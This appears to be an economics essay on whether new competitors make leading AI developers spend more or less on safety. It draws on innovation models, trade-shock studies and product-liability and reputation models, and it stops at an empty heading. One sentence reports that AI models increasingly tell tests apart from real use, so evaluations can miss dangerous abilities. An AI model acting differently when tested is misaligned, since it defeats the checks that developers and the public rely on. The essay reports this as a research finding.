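# Does competition from entrants raise or lower safety investment at leading AI firms?

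## What counts as safety investment and as competitive pressure

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and new rivals keep arriving. To make their models safer, these companies test them for dangerous abilities before release, train them to refuse harmful requests and watch for misuse afterwards. This work takes staff, computing power and time that could go into improving the next model or releasing it sooner. Accounts differ on whether companies do more or less safety work when a competitor starts to catch up.

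On one account, competition forces firms to cut corners. Buyers can see a model's price and how well it writes code, but very little of the testing behind it. Much of the harm a model can do also falls on people who never bought it, such as victims of fraud or cyberattacks, so a careful firm pays for precautions while much of the benefit goes to others. If it holds a model back for two more months of testing and a rival doesn't, customers move to the rival and use the less tested model anyway. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field to which more than 100 experts contributed. They write that firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and that delaying a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They describe these incentives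 but do not measure how often firms gave in to them.

On the other account, competition forces firms to improve their products, including their safety. A monopolist can sell a faulty product and keep its customers because they have nowhere else to go. Once a close substitute exists, one bad failure can send them to it, especially if they are businesses that let a model handle their files and payments. Bengio and colleagues also lend this view some support, warning that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. The evidence is firmer for a weaker claim, that rivalry improves AI products in ways users notice. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that OpenAI issued seven updates in the twenty months after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, several of them shortly after a rival had taken first place in a public ranking. Over the same period,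 it more than tripled the model's speed and cut the price of a given amount of output by 92%. Speed and price are easier for competition to improve, though, because anyone can observe them.

Both accounts assume that firms do what wins and keeps customers. They differ on how much customers can tell about a product's safety, how much of the harm falls on them, and how many sales a firm loses by delaying.

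### Four meanings of safety investment

Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time, including release delays, that a firm spends on reducing the harm its product may do. One of these can rise while another falls, and people who disagree about whether a firm is becoming more careful are often looking at different ones.

The simplest measure of safety investment is total spending on safety. Another is the safety share, the fraction of a firm's development resources that goes to safety rather than to speed or capability. Suppose a firm has 100 units of resources and puts 10 into safety. A rival enters the market, and investors give the firm more money to compete, so it now has 200 units and puts 16 into safety. Total safety spending has risen by 60%, but the safety share has fallen from 10% to 8%. The firm's claim of a record safety budget and a critic's claim that safety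 has lost ground inside the company would both be true.

Whether the amount or the share of safety work matters more depends on how the danger grows. Some safety research produces methods that a firm can reuse on every model it trains, such as a reliable way to detect when a model is lying, and 16 units buy more of this research than 10 did. Other safety work has to keep pace with capability, because each new ability needs its own tests and safeguards. In the example, capability work has grown from 90 units to 184, so safety work per unit of capability work has fallen from 0.11 units to about 0.09. If most of the danger grows with capability, the firm has become less safe despite its bigger budget. The share can also rise while the amount of safety work falls. A struggling firm that shrinks to 60 units and keeps 8 for safety has raised its safety share to 13% but does less safety work than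 before.

The time a firm spends testing a model before release is separate from the size of its testing staff, since a firm can double the staff and halve the weeks they have. Testing time is probably the part of safety investment most exposed to competition, because how much a firm loses by testing for another week depends on when its rivals launch. The same amount of testing can also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a test of the same length can miss dangerous abilities. Release dates are also hard for outsiders to interpret. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 to selected users only at first, which might reflect caution or a shortage of computing power.

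Openness about faults means publishing test results, reporting incidents and admitting what went wrong. It takes few staff and little computing power, but it can reduce sales and gives information to competitors and critics. It counts as safety investment because outsiders can check only what they know about, and because other developers can look for the same fault in their own models. It also makes simple comparisons misleading, since a firm that reports twenty faults looks worse than one that hides forty. Firms give up less by being open about their plans than about their faults. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they intend to manage the risks of more capable models. Evidence on how well such practices work in the real world remains limited.

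### Four kinds of pressure

Competitive pressure is anything rivals do, or might do, that makes a firm worse off if it carries on as before. An incumbent is a firm already established at or near the front of its market, and an entrant is a firm new to the market. A challenger is any firm, new or old, that is behind the leaders and trying to catch them. A large old company can be a challenger, and an entrant that succeeds becomes an incumbent. Anthropic, for example, was an entrant when former OpenAI employees started it in 2021, and five years later it is one of the firms that others are trying to catch.

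The clearest form of competitive pressure is a new firm entering the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three, according to Korinek and Vipra. They took this as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

The threat of entry can affect incumbents before any new firm appears, if they cut prices or hurry their releases to deter entrants. The strength of the threat depends on the cost of entry. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Such costs shut out most start-ups but are much less of an obstacle to a company that is already rich from another business, such as Amazon, which published a large model on 1 December 2026.

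Pressure also rises when existing products become closer substitutes and prices fall, even if the number of firms stays the same. Korinek and Vipra calculated that in November 2024, users comparing answers side by side would have preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This was close to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical goods undercut one another until the price falls to cost. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear that free or cheap models will stay good enough to turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leaders' profit margins. This pressure can lower or raise safety investment. Thin margins leave less money for testing and less future profit to protect by being careful, but customers with a good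 substitute can quickly switch away from a careless firm.

A large prize for arriving first can put pressure on two firms even when both have healthy margins and no entrant is in sight. If the first to arrive keeps the market, a firm can lose a great deal by delaying even a week. Korinek and Vipra noted that companies were spending heavily to enter a market worth only about $3 billion in 2023, and inferred that they expected far larger rewards later. The rewards have since grown. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two largest AI developers, put yearly revenue at the current rate at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, and valued each company at well over a trillion dollars. Sums this large increase both what a company could lose by delaying and what it could lose in a scandal.

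The four tend to occur together, as when a big prize draws in entrants who then cut prices. They are still worth separating, because most evidence bears on only one or two. A study of what a shop does when a competitor opens across the street measures actual entry, and perhaps falling prices, but it provides almost no evidence about a race for a trillion-dollar prize.

### The frontier AI market in December 2026

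A frontier firm is a company whose AI models are among the most capable. In early December 2026, three companies clearly fit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most commonly quoted scores come from Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on every developer's models and combines the results into an index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the first two places on 18 November, with Google's newest model third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Fable 5.2 still led on 3 December, when the AI researcher Raschka compared models on a related scale in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

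The order behind that snapshot changes quickly. In August xAI, which now goes by the name SpaceXAI, drew level with OpenAI and trailed only Anthropic, at prices more than 60% below both, as Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) records. Google, which had gone more than seven months without a new model above its lighter "Flash" class, rejoined the top three on 30 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index, on which Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places and Google the sixth, so that xAI had dropped behind all three. One day after that Google was first, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported, and by mid-November it was third again. (Scores from before and after the change do not compare. GPT-6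 Astra went from 53 to 57 between the two versions.)

Meta is an old and very rich company, but in AI it is a challenger. On 12 October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the new Muse Wonder models brought the company "to the frontier", a claim that The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) attributed to the company. Muse Wonder scored 44 on Artificial Analysis' index, according to *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The leader had scored 58 a fortnight earlier, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46. However, a larger version, Muse Wonder Full, led one of the index's nine tests in October. Overall, Meta is behind the three leaders and not clearly ahead of the best Chinese developer.

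Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Raschka measured how far these models trail the leaders by counting the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in some fields. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills.

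The order of companies changes with the measure used. On the website Arena, users vote between anonymous answers. In its ranking for the third week of November, as summarised in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the first three places, Meta came fourth and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 seventh, while no Chinese model made the top twenty. The votes measure what users like, and many of the differences were too small to be meaningful. Still, a rival may put pressure on a company that sells to the general public but very little on one that sells to programmers.

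If a firm leads a model that anyone can download by 93 days, adding a month of testing gives up about a third of that lead. The true lead may be longer, since Raschka compared only public models and the leading companies keep more capable ones in house. This measure therefore understates the lead of a firm that holds back a finished model for testing.

### Why the evidence has to come partly from other industries

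The ideal test would track safety investment at many frontier firms, only some of which faced a new rival. AI has no such comparison group, because there are only three leaders and a handful of companies behind them, and all have faced the same rivals at the same time since the commercial race began with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The companies also disclose very little about their safety spending. Makers of drugs, cars and aircraft have competed for many decades, and public authorities have counted many of the deaths and injuries involving their products. This evidence needs adjusting before it can be applied to AI, because the harms and rules differ. A defective car often hurts the person who bought it, and a drug maker must pass an approval gate, a legal requirement that a product pass an outside check before anyone may sell it.

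The evidence therefore comes from four sources. Economic models show which assumptions lead firms to take more or less care under competitive pressure, and statistical studies measure how product quality changed when rivals entered ordinary markets. The other two sources are the histories of the three older industries and what AI companies wrote and did up to December 2026.

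## The inverted-U model of competition and innovation, and its tests

Joseph Schumpeter, writing in the 1940s, thought that competition hurts innovation. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit from the result, and it can expect little profit if rivals can soon match the new product and push its price down. Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962. A monopolist that invents a better product mostly takes sales from its own old one. If the old product earns it 10 a year and the new one would earn 12, the invention is worth only 2 a year to the monopolist, but 12 to a firm that earns nothing today. Competition lowers both the profit a firm makes after innovating, which Schumpeter considered, and the profit it makes before, which Arrow considered. Its effect on a firm's effort to innovate depends on which it lowers more.

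*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents a model in which competition can raise or lower innovation, depending on whether a firm is level with its rival or behind it. The model covers innovation in general and does not include safety, but it is the usual starting point for the claim that leaders respond to competition by trying harder.

### How the step-by-step model works

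Every industry in the model has two firms that make the same good. Each innovation moves a firm one step up a technology ladder and multiplies its output per worker by a fixed factor. An industry is level if both firms are on the same step, and unlevel if one firm (the leader) is one step above the other (the laggard). A laggard has to catch up before it can get ahead. The gap never exceeds one step, because whenever the leader moves up again, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology.

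In an unlevel industry, the leader prices the laggard out of the market and earns a profit of π₁, while the laggard earns nothing. Level firms' profits depend on how hard they compete. If they undercut each other until the price equals the cost, both earn nothing, and if they collude perfectly, each earns half of π₁. The measure of competition, Δ, is the fraction of π₁ that a level firm does not earn, which runs from 0.5 under perfect collusion to 1 under full price competition. A level firm therefore earns (1 − Δ)π₁ and would gain Δπ₁ by getting ahead.

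Firms choose how fast to innovate. A firm that picks the rate n, which is roughly its chance of success per unit of time, pays n²/2, so each increase in speed costs more than the one before. A laggard gets an extra rate h for free by copying the leader. Each firm raises n until a little more speed costs as much as it is worth, and for firms that care about future profits as much as present ones, this happens at

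level firm: n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

laggard: n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

The level firm's rate rises with Δ. In this model, stiffer competition lowers level firms' profits without raising the leader's, so level firms work harder to get ahead. This is the escape-competition effect. The laggard's rate falls as Δ rises, because competition reduces the profit it would earn as a level firm if it caught up. This is the Schumpeterian effect. The laggard keeps trying even when level firms earn nothing, because drawing level gives it a chance to become the leader later.

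In the model, the leader of an unlevel industry spends nothing on innovation, because the laggard would move up with it and the lead wouldn't widen. The model therefore can't be used to predict how a clear leader reacts when a challenger closes in, which is a serious gap. The escape-competition effect applies to firms that are already level. The closest match in AI is Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which kept changing places in the rankings during autumn 2026.

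Since competition pushes level firms and laggards in opposite directions, its effect on total innovation depends on how much of the time industries are level, and competition changes that as well. A level industry becomes unlevel as soon as either firm innovates, which happens at the rate 2n₀. An unlevel industry becomes level when the laggard innovates or copies, at the rate n₋₁ + h. When competition is weak, level firms are in no hurry to break away and laggards have a good reason to catch up, so industries are level more often, and a bit more competition mostly reaches firms that it spurs on. When competition is already intense, level firms soon separate and laggards are slow to return, so a further increase mostly reaches firms that it discourages. Total innovation, counting both breakaways and catch-ups, is

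I = 4n₀(n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

and it can rise with competition at first and then fall. On a graph this looks like an upside-down U, hence the name inverted U.

Suppose each innovation doubles output per worker, which makes the leader's profit half of the industry's sales (π₁ = 0.5), and laggards copy at a rate of h = 0.3. With perfect collusion, n₀ is √(0.09 + 0.5) − 0.3, or 0.47. The same calculation for three degrees of competition gives:

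| Competition (Δ) | Level firm's effort (n₀) | Laggard's effort (n₋₁) | Share of time level | Total innovation (I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

Total innovation peaks at Δ = 0.725, but its highest value is only about 2% above its lowest. Over the same range, level firms increase their effort by 59% and laggards cut theirs by 37%. At least in this example, competition affects who innovates much more than it affects total innovation.

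The model can also produce shapes other than an inverted U. With no copying (h = 0) and the same profit, total innovation falls throughout as competition increases, from 0.76 under perfect collusion to 0.69 under full competition. With twice as much copying (h = 0.6), it rises throughout, from 0.75 to 0.89. Easy copying keeps industries level more of the time, so the escape-competition effect applies more often. Predicting how competition affects innovation in a new industry would therefore require knowing how quickly its laggards can copy as well as how competitive it is.

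### Evidence for the curve

Aghion and colleagues tested the curve on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and measured competition as one minus the average profit margin. After they allowed for permanent differences between industries, patents rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, where profits are around 5% of sales, and then fell. The peak was close to the median, so there were many observations on both sides.

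The causation could run the other way, since a firm that innovates successfully may end up with a market to itself. To address this, "Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" used changes in competition caused by the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market, and the remedies that followed investigations by Britain's competition authority. These policies reached different industries in different years, for reasons that had little to do with innovation. The curve estimated from these changes was nearly identical to the original one.

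They also confirmed two further predictions of the model. Technology gaps between firms were wider in more competitive industries, and the curve was steeper where firms were close together. When they measured innovation by spending on research and development (R&D) instead of patents, they found an inverted U again, but it wasn't statistically significant. The sample was much smaller because British firms did not have to report R&D spending before 1990, and most didn't. The R&D result is more relevant to safety investment, which is also a form of spending.

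The statistician Andrew Gelman was unconvinced by the original graph, partly because the paper had relied heavily on a quadratic curve, which cannot level off without eventually turning down. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, Gelman (2025) replaced the quadratic with two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, so that the right-hand part could rise, stay flat or fall. It fell, and he put the probability of a rise followed by a fall at more than 99%. However, this result depends on the assumption, also made in the original paper, that the curve has the same shape in every industry.

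In a longer blog post, *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), Gelman set out the intermediate steps. Before he adjusted for differences between industries, the evidence for a bend was very weak, and in most versions the uncertainty was larger than the estimate itself. The bend became clear only when he compared each industry with itself over time. He also doubted that patents and profit margins were good measures of innovation and competition. For example, the furniture industry had surprisingly many patents, and electricity and gas suppliers went from none to a lot within a few years. He concluded that the study had described the shape correctly, with some luck, but that calling it "strong evidence" about innovation and competition went too far.

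The assumption that the curve has the same shape in every industry matters for applying it outside these 17. The data contain 354 yearly observations, about 21 per industry, which is not many for estimating a separate curve for each. If the true curves differ, the peak at a 5% profit margin is an average over furniture, textiles, telecoms and the rest, and is no guide to where the peak would be for AI, or whether there would be one.

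Studies using other data have reached conflicting results. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied listed American manufacturers, using exchange rates to isolate changes in competition, and found a mildly negative relation with no rising part. Hashmi argued that the results differed because firms in British industries were closer to each other in technology than firms in American ones, and found support for this in the data. That would fit the model, although the two samples also differed in other ways. FORRT's *Competition and Innovation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2011 reanalysis in which Correa concluded that the original inverted U does not hold. Cincera, Ince and Marques Santos (2024), who measured spending instead of patents, found an inverted U among the world's biggest R&D spenders between 2007 and 2016. They also found that the effect of competition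 differed between incumbents and new entrants, and between manufacturing and services.

The inverted U therefore seems to be a real pattern in some data, but not one general enough to predict what will happen in another industry.

### Evidence for the two effects behind it

The model's more basic prediction is that competition makes firms near the frontier try harder and firms far behind give up. This prediction has better support than the curve, including from a study that looked directly at entry. *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2009) examined what British incumbents did after foreign companies opened new plants in their industry. Companies that operate internationally tend to use the most advanced technology. An incumbent close to the frontier can hope to survive such an entrant by innovating, but one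 far behind will probably lose whatever it does, so it has less reason to invest in innovation.

The study followed 5,161 British establishments from 1987 to 1993 and measured how far each industry lagged behind the same industry in the United States. The European single market, British privatisations and merger decisions all affected the amount of foreign entry. This variation helped to separate the effect of entry from the tendency of foreign firms to go where local competition is weak. A typical increase in foreign entry, equal to half a percentage point of the industry's employment, raised later growth in output per worker by 2 percentage points in industries close to the US level and by 0.7 points in the middle of the range. In industries far behind, it lowered growth by 0.6 points. These effects are large compared with average growth of about 1%.

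Output per worker can also rise because incumbents copy the newcomer, so Aghion and colleagues repeated the test with patents, using a separate set of 174 companies. They found the same split between industries near the frontier and far from it. New British firms, by contrast, had no measurable effect on incumbents, probably because most were small, used older technology and were struggling to survive, so they weren't a threat. If AI is similar, one entrant as strong as xAI probably puts more pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI than dozens of small firms do, and the number of start-ups is a poor measure of that pressure.

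One important difference from the AI market is that "near the frontier" in this study describes a whole British industry compared with its American counterpart, rather than one company compared with its direct rival. The results therefore show how advanced incumbents respond to advanced entrants, but don't isolate how the leading firm responds when the second-place firm gains on it.

In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) ran a laboratory experiment that matched the model more closely. They paired up players in Zurich, most of them students, and each pair acted as the two firms in an industry. In each round, one player could buy a chance of moving up a step. A 50% chance cost 150 points, and nobody could go above 80%. A leader earned 200 points a round and a laggard earned nothing. Level players earned 100 points each in the version without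 competition and nothing in the version with full competition. Laggards got 30 percentage points added to their chance of success for free, to represent copying.

In one experiment with 86 players, the researchers assigned starting positions at random, so differences in skill couldn't explain the results. Level players invested 35% more under full competition than under none in games likely to last a long time, and 28% more in games likely to end soon. Laggards invested 20% less in the long games and 42% less in the short ones. The difference between long and short games fits the model, because laggards in a long game can expect to catch up and then get ahead, so the fact that level players earn nothing discourages them less.

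The time horizon may matter for AI too. A challenger with a rich parent company and years of funding resembles the player in a long game. Under the model, competition should discourage it less than it would a start-up that has to raise money again within months.

In another experiment, 118 players played for 50 rounds. Competition made pairs less likely to be level, as the model predicts, but total investment rose steadily with competition instead of following an inverted U. The leading player in each pair finished on step 11.7 on average without competition, 12.2 with moderate competition and 13.5 with full competition. Laggards contributed to the rise because they also invested more under full competition in the early rounds, when most of the game was still ahead. The model allows a steady rise, so the result doesn't refute it, but it doesn't support the idea that strong competition must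 eventually reduce total investment. Unlike AI companies, the players also knew exactly what each investment would buy and how much a lead would earn them.

China's growth as an exporter put real companies under far more pressure than this, and studies of its effect on innovation have reached opposite conclusions. In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) matched American patents to more than 6,000 listed companies and compared industries with fast and slow growth in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. American demand can also increase imports, so they used China's sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China. An increase in Chinese imports equal to 1% of the American market reduced patents by a little over 1% and R&D spending by about 1%. Two other approaches based on changes in trade policy gave similar results.

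Autor and colleagues' result depends on separating the effect of Chinese imports from patenting trends already under way in two industries. Computer makers faced a surge of these imports while their patenting was booming, and chemical companies faced far fewer imports while their patenting was stagnant. As a result, patents and Chinese imports appear to rise together in the raw figures for the 1990s. Both patenting trends began before the imports arrived, and the relation turned negative once Autor and colleagues accounted for those trends.

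The damage tended to be greater at companies that were already less profitable or had less capital per worker, which fits the Schumpeterian effect. On the whole, patents fell about as much as sales, employment and R&D spending, so innovation declined because the firms shrank and remained roughly the same share of their activity. But at the weaker companies, patents fell faster than sales. If safety followed the same pattern, a strong firm under pressure would cut its safety budget but keep safety's share of total spending, while a weak firm would cut both.

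Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade induced technical change?*, had found the opposite in twelve European countries, where innovation increased in the companies most exposed to Chinese imports. Autor and colleagues speculated that the inverted U could reconcile the two results, since American industries have wider gaps between their best and worst firms, so more of their firms would be laggards. However, part of the European result may not need to be reconciled with the American one.

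Many of the European companies had no patents in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so the original study added one to every count before calculating growth. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, showed how much this can distort small numbers. Between 2000 and 2005, average patents per company fell by 94% both in the textile industries most exposed to China (from 0.72 to 0.042) and in other textile industries (from 1.97 to 0.11), though much of the fall was an artefact of recent applications still pending. After adding one, the falls become 39% and 63%, and the exposed companies seem to have done better. The original study included a check that should have avoided the problem, but Campbell and Mau found coding errors in it. When they corrected these one at a time, the positive effect disappeared, and in the intended version of the check, Chinese imports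 reduced patenting.

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) replied that the criticism concerned only one of their nine results. The others included higher productivity, more use of information technology, and faster growth among technologically advanced companies. That is a fair defence of the paper as a whole, but the patent evidence that Chinese competition encouraged innovation is now weak, and patents are the measure the paper shares with the American study.

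The results of the Chinese import studies and the study of foreign plants may differ partly because the type of competition differed. Companies that built plants in Britain brought advanced technology, whereas Chinese exporters in those years competed mostly on price. AI companies face both types, the first from rivals with equally capable models and the second from cheaper open-weight models. The American results suggest that price pressure can reduce innovation simply by shrinking the firm. This is less of a danger to an AI company as long as investors will cover its losses.

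### What carries over to safety

These studies measured patents, productivity, R&D spending and students' choices, but not safety. In the model behind them, firms invest in what puts them ahead. The escape-competition effect applies to safety only if safety also puts a firm ahead and doesn't use up resources the firm needs for speed.

A level firm under pressure invests in whatever will win customers from its rival. That includes some safety work, provided buyers can see the results. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants one that rarely deletes the wrong files, and a developer that can show a lower error rate may win the contract. Hardly anyone chooses an AI model because its developer tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Competition between level firms should therefore encourage work on reliability, but the inverted-U model gives no reason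 to expect it to encourage weapons tests. Innovations in that model benefit their buyers and harm nobody, so its firms never have a reason to protect outsiders.

In the worked example, more innovation can leave less labour for safety work. When competition goes from its lowest to its highest value, the escape-competition effect raises a level firm's innovation rate from 0.47 to 0.74. Innovating at rate n takes n²/2 units of labour, so the labour used for innovation rises from 0.11 units to 0.28. Suppose the firm has 0.4 units of skilled labour in total, and safety work, which wins it no customers, gets whatever is left. Safety work then falls by more than half, from 0.29 units to 0.12.

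The assumption that the supply of labour is fixed is a strong one. If competition brings in new investment, the firm can hire more people for both safety and other work, and the amount of safety work may rise even as its share falls. But there are only so many experienced researchers, and the firm can't buy more time before a rival's launch. Testing time is again the part of safety investment most at risk. Work that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as training it to follow instructions accurately, is most likely to gain.

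The best open-weight model was about three months behind the leaders in December 2026, which suggests that laggards in AI catch up quickly. In the model, fast copying makes it more likely that competition raises total innovation, even when competition is already fierce. But it also lowers the reward for each invention. Under full competition, a level firm's effort in the example drops from 1.00 with no copying (h = 0) to 0.57 with h = 0.6. A company that invests in safety to get ahead therefore has a reason to keep its methods secret, because publishing them would let rivals catch up sooner. That secrecy would leave other companies' models less safe than they could be.

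For challengers, the predictions are reversed. If safety wins customers, a challenger that is far behind should invest less in safety when competition increases, because catching up is worth less. If safety competes with speed for resources, a discouraged challenger would have some to spare. In the example, the laggard's spending on innovation falls from 0.07 units to 0.03. It might spend the difference on safety, but it seems more likely to save it. The American companies that lost sales to Chinese imports cut staff, capital and research together. A challenger that is running out of money would probably cut its safety team too.

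## Models of product safety, reputation and liability

Economists who study accident law model safety directly, as a feature that costs money and reduces the harm a product does, whereas the innovation models contain no accidents. They start from a result in which competition has no effect on safety.

### The benchmark of no effect

*Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) sets out a benchmark in which a firm chooses how safe to make each unit it sells. Suppose the firm can spend 1 per unit on safety and leave the buyer with expected harm of 5, spend 2 and leave harm of 2, or spend 4 and leave harm of 1. Safety spending and expected harm total 6, 4 and 5, so spending 2 is best for society.

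The level of safety that minimizes the sum of safety spending and expected harm is also best for the firm. Suppose that at this level each unit requires 2 in safety spending and causes 2 in expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm must compensate every injured buyer however careful it was, so it pays both amounts. If it owes buyers nothing, those who know the risk will pay 2 less for the product, and the firm loses the same amount through the lower price. Because the sum is the same for every unit, the best level of safety doesn't depend on how many units the firm sells. A monopolist and a firm with fifty rivals therefore choose the same level of safety, and competition affects only the price and the quantity sold.

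This requires that buyers know how safe each product is or can count on full compensation. The harm must also fall on buyers and grow in proportion to use, and safety must cost a fixed amount per unit. AI fits these assumptions badly, since buyers see little of the testing, much of the harm falls on outsiders, and a developer pays for most of its safety work once per model, however many people use it. The assumption about what buyers know matters most. As Daughety and Reinganum point out, a firm would spend nothing on safety if it owed no compensation and nobody could observe how safe its product was, and rational buyers would expect this.

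### When safety is an up-front cost

Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million and prevents $1 of expected harm per customer. It pays for itself at a firm with 150 million customers, but if an entrant splits the market and each firm ends up with 80 million, it pays for itself at neither. Daughety and Reinganum model firms that first invest in safe design and then decide how much to sell. They likewise find that when there are more firms, each sells less and so invests less in safety. *Product Liability Influences Incentives for Horizontal Mergers* (Cosnita-Langlais, Friehe and Langlais, 2024) uses a simpler version in which a firm's safety level is directly proportional to its sales.

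In these models, a larger market increases safety investment. If the market doubles while a second firm enters, each firm can have as many customers as the monopolist had, so the testing programme is still profitable. Entry into a fast-growing market like AI is therefore less of a threat to safety than entry into a stagnant one.

Closer substitutes can raise safety investment even where additional firms lower it. A firm that makes its product safer takes sales from its rivals, and it gains more this way when products are similar, because customers switch more easily. Daughety and Reinganum find that as products become more alike, safety first falls and then rises slightly. Their formula implies that, at any given level of safety, a slight improvement is worth 16% less to one of two firms with fairly similar products than to a monopolist. It is worth 11% less if the two firms' products are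 identical apart from safety, and 36% less if four firms sell such identical products, so in this example the number of firms matters much more than how similar the products are.

A firm can win customers from rivals by being safer only if customers can see the difference. Daughety and Reinganum describe a 2015 model by Baumann and Friehe in which neither buyers nor rivals observe a firm's safety, and firms invest too little because safety wins them no sales. In another model Daughety and Reinganum review, buyers know the industry's average safety but can't tell firms apart, so each firm shares the benefit of its own care with its competitors. This could easily happen in AI if people react to one company's scandal by trusting all chatbots less.

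### The reputation premium

A customer who can't judge a product before buying it can still refuse to buy it again. In Klein and Leffler's (1981) model, from *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, this threat keeps a firm honest when the price exceeds the cost by enough that the future profits the firm would lose by cheating outweigh what it would gain now. Those future profits are the reputation premium. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the margin has to be.

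Suppose a safe product costs 10 to make and an unsafe one that looks the same costs 6. A firm that cuts corners saves 4, but buyers find out and never return. A firm that stays safe goes on earning its margin in every later period. At a discount rate of r per period, those later margins are worth the margin divided by r today, so the firm stays safe if

(price − 10) / r ≥ 10 − 6

At a discount rate of 0.10, the margin must be at least 0.4, so the price must be at least 10.4. Now suppose the firm has a 15% chance of being displaced by a rival in each period, however careful it is. Future profits are then worth less to it, which raises the effective discount rate to about 0.30, so the margin must be at least 1.2 and the price at least 11.2.

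Entry tends to lower prices as well as raise the risk of displacement, and the two together can lead a firm to cut corners when neither would alone. Suppose a firm charges 11.5, and safety is more profitable than cutting corners at any price above 10.4. If only the risk of displacement rises, that threshold increases to 11.2, and the firm stays safe because its price is still higher. If only its price falls, to 11, it stays safe because the threshold is still 10.4. If both happen, cutting corners is more profitable because the price of 11 is below the threshold of 11.2.

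Faults that are hard to notice have the same effect as a higher discount rate. An earlier version of the work, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, names safety features as something buyers may fail to detect even after purchase. If buyers have only a one-in-four chance of noticing an unsafe product in each period, the required margin in the example rises from 0.4 to 1.6. Incident reports and outside tests, such as crash-test ratings for cars, lower the margin by making bad products easier to spot.

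A legal minimum standard also helps, by limiting how much a firm can save by cutting corners. If the cheapest product the law allows costs 8 instead of 6, the firm can save only 2, and the margin it needs falls by half. In this model regulation supports reputation, and that support may matter most when competition has already made margins thin.

In Shapiro's model, the premium survives even though anyone can enter the market, because a newcomer has no reputation and can at first charge only the price of the unsafe product. If a safe product costs 10 to make and an unsafe one sells for 6, the newcomer initially loses 4. It then earns 0.4 per period, which is worth exactly 4 when discounted at 0.10 per period, so entry brings no net gain. An AI start-up might face this kind of barrier, but Google, Meta and Amazon probably faced a much lower one because they were already well known from other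 businesses.

Buyers also need to know whether a high price reflects a high margin. Rasmusen and Perri (2001) note that a price premium can reassure buyers only if they know the firm's production costs. Few customers know what it costs to run an AI model, so a high price may reflect only high running costs.

It is hard to say how large the premium is for frontier firms. If the thin margins of late 2024 were permanent, these firms would have almost nothing to lose, but the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI imply that investors expect large profits later. A company with thin margins now can still lose a great deal from a scandal if it expects to survive to collect those profits.

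### Whether rivals strengthen or weaken reputation

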